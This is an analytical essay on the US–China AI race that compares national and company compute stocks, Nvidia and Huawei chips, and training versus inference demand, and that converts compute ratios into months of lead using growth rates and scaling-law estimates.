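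China has some strengths in those races. Developers on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, have downloaded Chinese models more often than American ones, according to Chan. Airbnb relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for its customer service agent. Chinese robot makers can use suppliers that already serve the electric vehicle and smartphone industries. One robot maker, Unitree, said it had made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

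Downloads are only a rough guide to economic benefit, and Chan acknowledges that American AI companies earn far more from their models. Some Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, also say they want to build AGI, so the difference in aims is only partial. The bigger disagreement is over whether AI will spread through the economy gradually, as electricity did, or take off. If it spreads gradually, a few months' lead in model quality may matter less than good factories and willing customers. If there is a takeoff, the leading developer could gain an advantage that wider adoption of older models would not offset.

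Both Chan and Chatham House would keep export controls. Chan would also put more effort into electricity supply, American open models and compute for university researchers. Chatham House would add checks on who can use advanced systems through the cloud and what they can do with them. These checks do little to restrict open models, which users can run on their own hardware, but those users still need chips.

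## The view that compute decides how widely AI is used, not who has the best model

Chan thinks China could gain a lot from AI by adopting it widely, even with slightly weaker models. Lennart Heim also thinks wide use matters more than having the best model, but he expects this to favor the United States because every use of AI occupies chips. He made this argument in *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), published by RAND, an American think tank where he was then a researcher. He predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, and argued that this would not mean the export controls had failed.

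### Why a small compute stock can produce a good model

Heim compares AI chips to factory equipment. A manufacturer with few production lines can still make one excellent product, but it cannot make many units or develop many other products. Similarly, a country that pools its few chips for one leading training run has few left for serving users, running agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) or supplying other developers. Its model can still match rivals' benchmark scores, because testing a finished model takes few chips.

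Heim put the American share of compute at 77 percent and the Chinese share at 12 percent, a ratio of about six and a half to one, although he also writes that the United States has roughly ten times as much. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute for all purposes at the end of 2025. A country with 12 percent could therefore give one developer about as much compute as OpenAI, but it would have almost none left for anyone else.

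Developers can do large training runs on Chinese chips, but each run takes much longer than it would on stronger chips. The delivery company Meituan says it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, estimated that the run took about 33 days and found Meituan's account technically plausible. Outsiders cannot verify the account, however, and LongCat performs below the leading models. For Kimi K3, a stronger model from Moonshot AI, he estimated that a training run would take roughly 49 days on 50,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips and about five days on the same number of Nvidia GB300s.

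Developing a model also takes compute beyond the final training run, because developers first test designs and data on smaller models. Cunningham thinks the final run may account for a fifth or less of a program's compute. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* reports a similar pattern at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu. A country that wants to match the best model must therefore pool far more chips than the final run needs, unless its developers can copy others' results.

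Like Harithas, Heim thinks a small stock of chips may no longer be enough if training runs keep growing. Leading runs used two chips in 2012 and clusters of hundreds of thousands in 2025. He estimates that China might need 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs to match 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s, and that the larger cluster would use more energy and be harder to engineer.

### How developers divide their compute

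According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 for inference and the other half for research and training. In 2024, according to press reports that Epoch AI collected, it spent $1.8 billion on inference, $3 billion on training and $1 billion on research compute, whose cost it spread over several years. Inference's share that year was therefore smaller, at a little under a third of the total.

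The even split for 2025 is approximate, and a separate Epoch AI analysis of GPT-5's finances assumed that 40 percent of OpenAI's compute went to inference. Both figures probably leave out the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts those chips at no more than about a quarter of OpenAI's fleet. Adding that much to the even split would raise inference to about 60 percent of the compute behind OpenAI's models. Anthropic, by contrast, spent most of its 2025 compute budget on research and training.

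These figures support Heim's claim that even American developers use only a fraction of their compute to train leading models. They also show that serving customers is only one of the other uses. Heim has wondered whether developers run their experiments at night, when fewer people use ChatGPT.

### Why demand for inference is growing

Models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A reasoning model writes many intermediate steps before it answers, so it generates far more tokens than the user sees. In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, an interview from the end of 2024, Heim gave the example of a reply that takes ten seconds instead of one. The same chips can then answer only a tenth as many questions.

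Agents add to demand because they run for long periods and keep rereading what they have already done. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens per second Nvidia's newest chips in place at the end of 2025 could generate if all ran Kimi K2.6, an open model. With 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, they could generate about 20 billion. With 128,000 tokens of input, which is more typical of a long agent task, they could generate only 500 million.

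The number of tokens that Google and other providers process has been growing about tenfold a year, while Epoch AI expected the world's inference capacity to grow 3.4 times a year. Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives a newer estimate that capacity for agent work grew 4.6 times in a year, still less than half as fast as tokens. But token counts don't account for model size. If users move simple tasks to smaller models, tenfold growth in tokens requires much less than tenfold growth in compute.

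Training now includes a great deal of inference. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. According to Cunningham, most of the time in this kind of training goes to generating answers rather than updating the model. Developers also use finished models to write training examples for new ones. Epoch AI sorts compute by purpose, so its figures would include all this under research and training, even though much of the work is the same as answering a customer.

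Nvidia's H20 is suited to inference, and the US government allowed its sale to China for some time. Heim criticized officials for acting slowly despite evidence that such chips helped Chinese developers build reasoning models. Because reinforcement learning relies on inference, a government that blocks training chips but allows sales of inference chips still helps its rival with part of training. For the same reason, a Chinese developer can run reinforcement learning on Huawei's chips and save its Nvidia chips for the earlier stage of training, in which the model learns from a huge body of text.

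### Why inference often depends on memory bandwidth

A model handles each request in two stages. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once and stores intermediate results. During decode, it writes the reply one token at a time, and for each token the chips must read the model's parameters and the stored results from memory.

Epoch AI worked through an example with Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. The model's trillion parameters take up about 500 gigabytes, which the rack can read from memory in 0.9 milliseconds. If 100 users each send 8,000 tokens and receive 1,000, Epoch AI's formulas give about 100 milliseconds of arithmetic for prefill but only one millisecond of memory traffic, because the rack reads the parameters once for all 800,000 input tokens. Decode takes 1,000 steps, and the rack reads the parameters again at each one. This takes about 920 milliseconds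 of memory traffic and 50 of arithmetic, so faster memory would shorten decode much more than a faster processor would.

Processing speed still matters for inference. Providers use processors that are idle during decode to start on other users' prompts, and in this example arithmetic becomes the limit again at around 870 simultaneous users. Long agent sessions also need a lot of memory. The stored results for 8,000 tokens take up about 280 megabytes per user, so 128,000 tokens would need about 4.5 gigabytes. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tests AI hardware, notes that long conversations force operators to move some of these results into slower memory.

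The first stage of training, like prefill, processes many tokens at once, so its speed depends mostly on how fast the chips do arithmetic. This is why Huawei's disadvantage can be smaller in inference. The table compares Nvidia's B300 with Huawei's 950DT, using figures from Epoch AI.

| | Nvidia B300 | Huawei Ascend 950DT | Nvidia's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | about $40,000 | about $20,000 (assumed) | |
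| 4-bit operations per second | 13,500 trillion | 2,000 trillion | 6.75 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 8,000 GB per second | 4,000 GB per second | 2 times |
| Operations per second, per dollar | 0.34 trillion | 0.10 trillion | 3.4 times |
| Bandwidth per dollar | 0.2 GB per second | 0.2 GB per second | none |

The tie in the last row depends on Epoch AI's guess at the price of the 950DT. If the 950DT cost $30,000, Nvidia would offer 1.5 times as much bandwidth per dollar. Cunningham modeled whole systems rather than single chips, and estimated that a GB300 delivers about three times as much inference as a 950DT and eight to ten times as much training. If the GB300 costs twice as much as the 950DT, it delivers about 1.5 times as much inference per dollar and four to five times as much training.

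Nvidia's more mature software could make the real gap wider. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reported a hundredfold improvement in inference performance within 26 days. Weaker chips also don't always do better at inference than at training. IFP estimated that a Chinese developer using Nvidia's H200 instead of its newer Blackwell chips would face a cost premium of roughly 50 percent for training and one to five times for inference, depending on the workload.

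Limited supply reduces the benefit of a good price. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce only about 320,000 950DTs in 2026, along with 430,000 of the older 910C and 750,000 of the 950PR, a version with slower memory designed for prefill. Together, these chips would have about a twenty-fifth of the processing speed of Nvidia's output and, if every Nvidia chip had the bandwidth of a B300, roughly a twelfth of its memory bandwidth. The gap in bandwidth is therefore about half the gap in speed, but still very large.

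Even so, a modest number of Huawei chips may be enough to serve DeepSeek's current customers. In a leaked transcript of an investor meeting, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said the company had an allocation of about 16,000 chips. Cunningham estimated that these could realistically process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion tokens a day with DeepSeek's larger V4 model, or 11 to 17 trillion if most requests went to the smaller one. He put demand from paying customers at 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day. These rough estimates leave out DeepSeek's free chat service, but they suggest that chip shortages would limit the company's growth more than its existing business.

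### Whether a slightly better model matters more

Heim's argument rests on the assumption that many copies of a good model are worth more than a few copies of a slightly better one. For routine work this seems right. A company that answers a million customer questions a day needs a lot of computing capacity, and a model that trails the leader by a few months will usually do. But if a model cannot solve a problem, ten times as many copies may not solve it either. A military hacking unit might prefer the one model that can find a flaw in an opponent's software, even if the unit could run only a few copies.

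Customers may also prefer the best model, since switching is easy. Heim mentioned in the ChinaTalk interview that GitHub had recently replaced OpenAI's model with one of Anthropic's in its coding tool. A developer with a slightly better model can therefore win customers quickly, but it needs enough chips to serve them and can lose them just as quickly to the next good model.

More compute can partly make up for a weaker model. Suppose a model solves a problem on one attempt in ten, and someone can reliably check the answers. With twenty independent attempts, it has an 88 percent chance of at least one success. Two countries with equally good models could get different results on hard problems because one has the compute to make many more attempts. This strengthens Heim's case for counting chips, but it also makes the distinction between having the best model and having the most compute less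 clear than he suggests. The distinction may be least clear in AI research, where a developer could use spare inference capacity to run copies of a model as researchers.

### Whether open models remove the limit

A company in Brazil or Germany can run an open Chinese model on Nvidia chips it owns or rents, so how widely the model spreads depends on the world's supply of compute rather than China's. For some tasks, users don't even need a data center. Epoch AI found in 2025 that open models able to run on a personal computer trailed the best models by less than a year.

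Smaller models also let a country run more agents on the same chips. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* cites an estimate that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once using leading models, or billions using efficient open ones. A country with a tenth of its rival's chips could therefore run as many agents as a rival using leading models, if it used smaller, less capable ones.

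Open models do less for China's own supply of AI services. A Chinese hospital or factory still needs access to chips to run a large model. When a foreign company runs a Chinese model, that company gets the customers' payments and data, and the developer may get nothing. Heim argues that this loss eventually affects model quality too, because a developer with fewer users has less training data and less revenue to buy chips for its next model. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that six leading Chinese AI firms earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

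A shortage of compute is only one possible reason for that difference. Chris Miller, who wrote a history of the chip industry, said in the same interview that renting AI chips reportedly cost less in China than in the United States in 2024. He took this as a sign that China either had enough chips or had little demand for them. The sharp rise in Chinese server prices since then suggests that supply is now a bigger part of the problem. Heim acknowledged that state subsidies could replace some of the missing revenue, which could let Chinese developers keep training strong models without first winning many paying users.

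## How large the gap is between countries and between single projects

Most counts give the United States between 70 and 80 percent of the world's AI compute. Estimates of China's share range from about 5 to 15 percent, except for one from a Chinese research institute that puts it at 39 percent. The counts differ mainly because they include different chips and because some assign compute to countries by location, while others use the owner or user.

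### Chips in China and chips China can use

By location, the United States has 72 percent of the compute added since 2022 and China about 10 percent, according to the October 2026 import count in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. That is a ratio of roughly seven to one. Counting by owner, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025, or a little over a million H100 equivalents. Google alone owned about five million.

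Much of the difference comes from chips that the ownership count leaves out. It excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates at about 660,000 H100e through 2025, or 3 percent of the world's stock. The true figure could be less than half or more than twice that. The count also excludes smaller Chinese chip designers, because Epoch AI tracks only Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* lists nine of these smaller designers, including Alibaba's T-Head, Baidu's Kunlunxin and Cambricon. Their chips total about 200,000 H100e, or another 1 percent. Adding both groups to the ownership count's 5 percent gives 9 percent, close to the import count's 10 percent. The match is partly luck, since customs records probably include only some smuggled chips.

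Neither count credits China with the chips its companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns a rented chip to the cloud company that provides it. ChinaTalk tried to include rentals, and its estimate has four parts:

| Source of compute | Estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
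| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The total is about 14 percent of the 20 million H100e that the leading chip designers had sold worldwide. A second analyst at ChinaTalk independently reached nearly the same number by estimating how many chips China would need to train and serve its models. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but ChinaTalk is confident in the total only to within an order of magnitude.

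Chinese developers can use rented chips abroad just as they use chips in China, so the 14 percent figure, which includes rented chips, better reflects what they could use at the end of 2025. But Washington can restrict access to rented chips, and has begun to do so with the remote-access rule of November 2026. The figure of 9 or 10 percent, which excludes them, is therefore a better estimate of what China could keep in a confrontation.

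### Why other counts differ

In a projection for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Harithas counted 14.3 million American chips and 4.6 million Chinese ones, without adjusting for speed. About 1.9 million of the Chinese chips were H20s and B20s, models Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. An H20 has about 15 percent of an H100's arithmetic speed. At ChinaTalk's conversion rates, and assuming an even mix where the projection groups two models together, the 4.6 million Chinese chips equal a little under 2 million H100e.

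The projection also included deliveries that never happened, because Washington stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025, after China had bought about 1.5 million. Estimates differ even for older purchases. CSIS counts 790,000 of Nvidia's A800 and H800 chips in China, while ChinaTalk counts about 240,000.

The AI Futures Project estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75 percent of advanced AI chips, China 15 percent and the rest of the world 10 percent, and noted a similar split in a dataset of more than 500 AI supercomputers. Such datasets record where known clusters are, but *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) warns that a cluster's location doesn't show who uses it, since many are available through the cloud. The datasets also miss unverified clusters, so the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures in Epoch AI's cluster data as lower bounds. China's share may also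 have fallen since 2024, as Epoch AI finds that the share Chinese companies own has shrunk over time.

A white paper from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, puts China's share of the world's "intelligent computing" at 39 percent and the United States' at 31 percent. Qian and Liu (2025) cite these figures in *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* but don't explain what "intelligent computing" covers.

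According to an official Chinese speech that a reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed out, China's AI compute reached 1.59 million petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second) by the end of 2025. If these are 16-bit operations, that equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million H100e inside China. But if that were 39 percent of the world's compute, the world total would be only about 4 million H100e, fewer than Google owned. The comparison is loose because the white paper that gives the 39 percent share is older than the speech. Still, it suggests that the official share is too high because it misses much of the compute outside China, and that China's own total may be about right.

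| Count | Date | What it measures | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, imports | since 2022 | Compute, by location | 72% | about 10% |
| Epoch AI, owners | end of 2025 | Compute, by owner, without smuggled chips | | just over 5% |
| ChinaTalk | end of 2025 | Compute in China or rented abroad | | about 14% |
| AI Futures Project | 2024 | Advanced AI chips | 75% | 15% |
| CSIS | end of 2025 (projected) | Number of chips, whatever their speed | 14.3 million | 4.6 million |
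| CAICT | before the end of 2025 | "Intelligent computing" | 31% | 39% |

The gap is probably still widening, since Huawei produces much less than Nvidia. Broadcom shipped Google TPUs equivalent to about 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI. That is more than ChinaTalk's estimate of all the AI compute in China at the end of 2025.

### The largest American developers

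Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, rate the G7 countries and their partners as dominant in both chips and cloud infrastructure, but only level with China in AI models. One possible reason is that no single American developer has anything close to the national total. Epoch AI estimated how much compute the five largest used for research, training and inference in December 2025:

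| Developer | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI's figure is the best supported, because the company has disclosed the power capacity of its data centers, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025. For Anthropic, Epoch AI relied partly on a figure of 1.4 gigawatts from an internal OpenAI memo. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because their parent companies also use chips for other purposes. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and outside analysts thought Meta used about half of its chips in mid-2025 to choose which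 ads and posts to show users.

The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e. Epoch AI concluded that the five developers probably had less than half of the world's working compute, but this depends on how long new chips take to install. If installation takes three months, about 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025, and the five had 38 percent of them. If it takes six months, 12 million were running, and the five had 51 percent. Smaller developers, companies that run open models, and systems for images, biology or recommendations probably used most of the rest.

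OpenAI thus had about as much compute as all the AI compute inside China, so a Chinese developer would have needed nearly every chip in the country to match it. Meituan says it trained LongCat 2.0 on 50,000 Chinese chips, a claim that Cunningham examined. Even if each chip were as fast as an H100, together they would provide less than 3 percent of OpenAI's total compute.

### The largest data centers

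The gap between single sites is wider still. Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has 1.1 million H100e. Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba's data center at Zhangbei has 130,000, about 12 percent of that. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000, or 7 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*.

Huawei began clearing land at Horinger in October 2023, opened the first building in June 2025 and reached 81,000 H100e in August 2026. A Google site in Nebraska had that much two years earlier, when it was the largest in the world. The capacity of the world's largest site has since doubled about every seven months. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028. By then, if construction goes to plan, the largest site will be Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million H100e, and Horinger will have less than 4 percent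 as much.

These comparisons show who can build very large clusters, but not how much compute each project has. SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and the coding-tool company Cursor, while OpenAI spreads its work across several sites that belong to Microsoft, Oracle and others.

### What pooling would do to the gap

China could reduce its disadvantage by putting most of its chips under one developer. In an example from the AI Futures Project, the United States has 75 percent of the world's compute and China has 15 percent, a fivefold gap. China puts 10 of its 15 percentage points into a national project. American companies stay separate, but the leading company's share of the world's compute grows from 10–15 percent to 15–20 percent. The leading American project then has only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as the Chinese one.

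The AI Futures Project considers this generous to China because it assumes that the controls are weakly enforced, that China merges most of its compute by 2027, and that American companies barely merge.

The estimates for the end of 2025 give a similar answer. ChinaTalk's figures put about 1.8 million H100e inside China. If Beijing had pooled two-thirds of that, the same fraction as in the example, its project would have had 1.2 million, about as much as Anthropic. How far ahead the United States would have been then depends on what its own developers did:

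| American side, end of 2025 | Compute (H100e) | Compared with a Chinese pool of 1.2 million |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI alone | 1.7 million | 1.4 times |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 2.9 million | 2.4 times |
| All five leading developers | 6.1 million | 5.1 times |

A full American merger would therefore restore the fivefold gap. The five developers together would still have had 3.4 times as much compute as all the chips in China combined. The table slightly overstates China's compute, because ChinaTalk counts chips that had been sold but perhaps not yet installed.

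### What limits pooling in China

A Chinese pool would contain many kinds of chips. ChinaTalk's count includes 1.5 million H20s, 650,000 Huawei 910Cs, 600,000 of the older 910Bs, early Nvidia models, smuggled Nvidia chips, and chips from the nine smaller Chinese designers. In a typical large training run, each chip processes its share of the data, and all of them combine their results before the next step, so slow chips hold up fast ones. Huawei's chips also need different software from Nvidia's, and Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented. A run that needed identical chips could not use much more compute than the 910Cs provide, which is about 500,000 H100e, or a little over a quarter of the compute in China.

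This limits a single training run more than it limits a project. A national developer could give each kind of chip the work that suits it, but it could not easily move chips from one job to another.

The chips are also far apart. A pool of 1.2 million H100e would fill about nine sites the size of Zhangbei. To train one model across several sites, a developer has to send updates between them. For a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, a full update is two terabytes. Sending it over a link that carries one terabit per second (an illustrative speed) would take 16 seconds. A developer can compress the updates or send them less often, but the model may learn less from each step. CSIS reports that China may already be training models across several data centers, but says this would require breakthroughs in methods that let each site keep training without waiting for the others.

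China is building networks to combine chips in different data centers. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a blog post from a data-center vendor, says that a test network linking 40 cities began operating in December 2025 and repeats a claim that it achieves 98 percent of the efficiency of a single data center. That figure seems optimistic for the largest training runs. Such a network could make existing chips easier to use together, but it wouldn't increase the number of chips China has.

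A national project would also have to get chips from companies that develop their own models. Huawei owns the chips at Horinger, and Alibaba owns those at Zhangbei. Beijing has ways to put pressure on them. According to CSIS, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang leads a party commission on science and technology, created in 2023, and a group that approves mergers in the chip industry and directs research money to it. But companies that expected to lose their chips to a national project might buy fewer of them. Beijing also doesn't directly control the million or so H100e that Chinese companies rent abroad. According to ChinaTalk, network delays probably rule out using these for large training runs, but that seems to matter only if a run is split between countries, and a company could train a model entirely at one foreign site.

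Pooling would also take chips away from existing customers, who, according to Lin, already use most of the available compute. If two-thirds of China's chips went to one project, everyone else, from search engines to factories, would have to share the remaining third or rely on the national developer.

### Whether American companies could merge

An American merger would also combine different chips. TPUs make up almost 4 million of Google's 5 million H100e, Amazon has its own Trainium chips, and most other companies use Nvidia's. Anthropic already uses all three, so a large developer can evidently use a mix. Distance between data centers would be less of a problem than in China, since Colossus 2 alone has nearly as much compute as the whole hypothetical Chinese pool.

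Ownership would probably be the harder part. OpenAI and Anthropic rent from cloud companies, some of which develop competing models, and Google and Meta would have to hand over chips that support their main businesses. OpenAI also serves around a billion users. A merged project that kept serving all these customers would have much less than 6.1 million H100e left for research and training.

### Signs of centralization in 2026

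American compute is becoming more concentrated without a government merger. The five largest owners' share rose from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. More compute is also going to the two leading independent developers. SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five leading developers, is now supplying Anthropic, a larger competitor. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 (about 300,000 H100e) and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year.

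Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working compute at the end of 2025. If they started at 20 percent and quadrupled their compute each year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 40 percent after two and a half years. Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration, and the compute would still be split between two competitors. The illustration still supports the AI Futures Project's assumption that the leading American company's share will grow.

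In China, the clearest plans for 2026 involve separate companies. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*, citing unnamed sources, reports that DeepSeek plans a data center of roughly one gigawatt in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, with a large order of Huawei chips, and that the site could begin partial operations in late 2027 or early 2028. At the efficiency Epoch AI projects for Horinger in 2028, a gigawatt would support about 400,000 H100e, a little over a third of what Colossus 2 has now. Beijing also let several internet companies import H200s separately, which is hard to reconcile with a policy of concentrating the best chips in one place.

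Beijing has a program to link the country's computing centers, the National Unified Computing Power Network, which began in 2022. CSIS describes it as China's most ambitious effort to centralize compute and compares it to an electrical grid. Like a grid, the network shares capacity among many users. It doesn't create a national developer, though it could help Beijing direct chips to one later.

None of this amounts to the national project that the AI Futures Project expected China to begin in 2026. A secret project is possible, since CSIS suggests that China could hide large clusters at aluminum smelters or near hydroelectric dams, where heavy power use would attract little attention. Satellite images might not reveal them. Epoch AI worked out when Horinger's buildings opened partly from the blur of spinning cooling fans, but it already knew the site's location.

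## How many months a compute advantage is worth

To turn a ratio of chips into a length of time, one also needs to know how fast both sides are growing. Suppose a follower has one unit of effective compute, the leader has R units, and both multiply what they have by G every year. After T years the follower has G^T units, so it reaches the leader's present level when G^T equals R. Solving for T with natural logarithms gives the time lead in years:

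T = ln R ÷ ln G

The lead stays at T years for as long as R and G stay the same.

Suppose the compute in leading training runs grows fivefold a year. The national ratio of 7.2 (the American share in Epoch AI's import count divided by the Chinese share) is then worth about 15 months. If both sides' algorithmic efficiency also triples each year, close to the rate Egan cites, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and the same ratio is worth about 9 months. A ratio of 1.5 to 2, which the AI Futures Project expects between the leading American developer and a pooled Chinese project, is worth 2 to 3 months at that combined rate.

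| Leader's advantage | Months of lead if only compute grows (5 times a year) | With a threefold efficiency gain (15 times) | With a sixfold efficiency gain (30 times) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 2 times | 5.2 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| 7.2 times | 14.7 | 8.7 | 7.0 |
| 10 times | 17.2 | 10.2 | 8.1 |
| 16 times | 20.7 | 12.3 | 9.8 |

Because of the logarithm, each doubling of the ratio adds the same number of months, about three at the combined rate. Going from 8 to 16 times a rival's compute adds no more time than going from parity to double. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* uses this to argue that American developers could give up a large share of their compute and lose less of their lead than most people expect. Giving up half would shorten their lead by about three months.

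Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* cites IFP's projection that smuggling at the usual rate would cut the American advantage in newly added compute from 31 times to 10 times. If total stocks eventually reached those ratios, smuggling would shorten the lead from about 15 months to 10, by the same arithmetic.

### Which ratio to use

The national compute ratio is useful for questions about countries, such as how long China will need before all its chips can do as much AI work as America's can now. If each country put the same share of its chips into one project, the ratio would also help predict which has the better model. But a model comes from a single developer, so the compute ratio between the leading projects is a better guide to who reaches a new capability first.

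China has not pooled its chips, so the present ratio between projects is probably well above 1.5 to 2. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Larger Chinese companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance are presumably closer to Anthropic. The ratios between American developers are small. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic, which would be worth less than two months, and 2.8 times as much as SpaceXAI, which would be worth less than five.

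The AI Futures Project expects a Chinese lag of three to six months, which is close to the table's first column for its ratio of 1.5 to 2 and longer than the lags in the other columns. Astral Codex Ten equates a tenfold advantage with one to two years, which implies that effective compute grows between 3 and 10 times a year. Anthropic cites a study that puts the American advantage at about 11 times if Washington strengthens its restrictions. That would be worth 18 months if only compute grew, but 11 months at the combined rate, just short of the 12 to 24 months Anthropic hopes for. A 24-month lead at the combined rate would take 225 times as much effective compute, so reaching it with an 11-fold advantage would require either slower growth or an end to leaks of American methods.

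### What happens when growth speeds up or slows down

The same ratio is worth more months when growth is slow. If effective compute only doubled each year, a ratio of 7.2 would be worth almost three years. If it grew a hundredfold each year, as it might once AI systems do much of the research, the same ratio would be worth five months. The leader has 7.2 times as much effective compute in both cases, but effective compute grows by 6 percent a month in the first and 47 percent in the second. A shrinking lag in months is therefore weak evidence that a follower is catching up.

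If the two sides grow at different rates, the lag between them can be measured in two ways. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, defines the backward-looking gap as the time since the leader had what the follower has now, and the forward-looking gap as the time the follower will need to reach what the leader has now. The backward-looking gap depends on the leader's past growth, and the forward-looking gap depends on the follower's future growth. If the leader has 7.2 times the follower's effective compute, and the leader's compute grows 15-fold a year while the follower's grows 10-fold, the backward-looking gap is 9 months, the forward-looking gap is 10 months, and the ratio rises by half each year. Most published lags are backward-looking, so they understate how long a follower that is losing ground will need to reach the leader's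 current level.

### From compute to capability

The formula treats developers with equal effective compute as equally capable. The main support for this is scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably as developers add compute and data. The gains are roughly logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same amount of capability.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure that amount. Benchmarks soon become too easy, so no single one can compare models from several years. The paper used 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks to estimate each model's capability, each benchmark's difficulty, and how sharply scores on each benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent, and scores follow an S-shaped curve on either side. The fit used neither release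 dates nor training compute, so any link it shows between capability and compute was not built in. Epoch AI uses the same method, on a different scale, for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

The researchers then related capability C to training compute F:

C = k ln F + b

Here b stands for the quality of a developer's methods and k for how much capability rises with compute. Comparing larger and smaller models trained with the same recipe separates the two. Across three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, with four models in each, k was 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, with an average of 0.168. Tenfold compute therefore adds about 0.39 units of capability. The best models were gaining 0.55 units a year, so a tenfold compute advantage is worth about eight months of progress, and a 7.2-fold advantage is worth about seven months.

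This is the same formula with a higher growth rate. By these estimates, effective compute grows about 26-fold a year, roughly sixfold from better methods and 4.5-fold from more compute. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, capability rose by 1.05 units on the researchers' scale and by 24 points on the ECI. If the two scales are matched on that basis, tenfold compute is worth about 9 ECI points. Ho and colleagues relate capability to the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete. On their conversion, at a ratio of 7.2, the leader's models can complete tasks about 3.4 times as long.

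The slope is the weakest part of the estimate. A ratio of 7.2 is worth five months with the lowest of the three slope values and nearly nine with the highest. The estimated gain from better methods is even less certain, ranging from 1 to 50 times a year, so how much efficiency matters remains unresolved. The LLaMA models in the fit also predate the first reasoning models. The researchers warn that the value of better methods may depend on the scale of training, which they did not have enough data to test.

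In the researchers' history of the leading models, progress sped up from 0.35 units a year to 0.69 around April 2024. At the average slope, the same 7.2-fold advantage was worth 11 months before that date and 6 months after it. The evidence for the speedup is moderate. The increase fell just short of the doubling that the researchers had set as their threshold, and their test falsely detected an acceleration in 38 percent of simulations that had none.

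### Lags that analysts have measured

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the best open-weight models four months, or 8 ECI points, behind the best closed ones. That gap is a fair guide to Chinese models too, because Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored higher than Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max.

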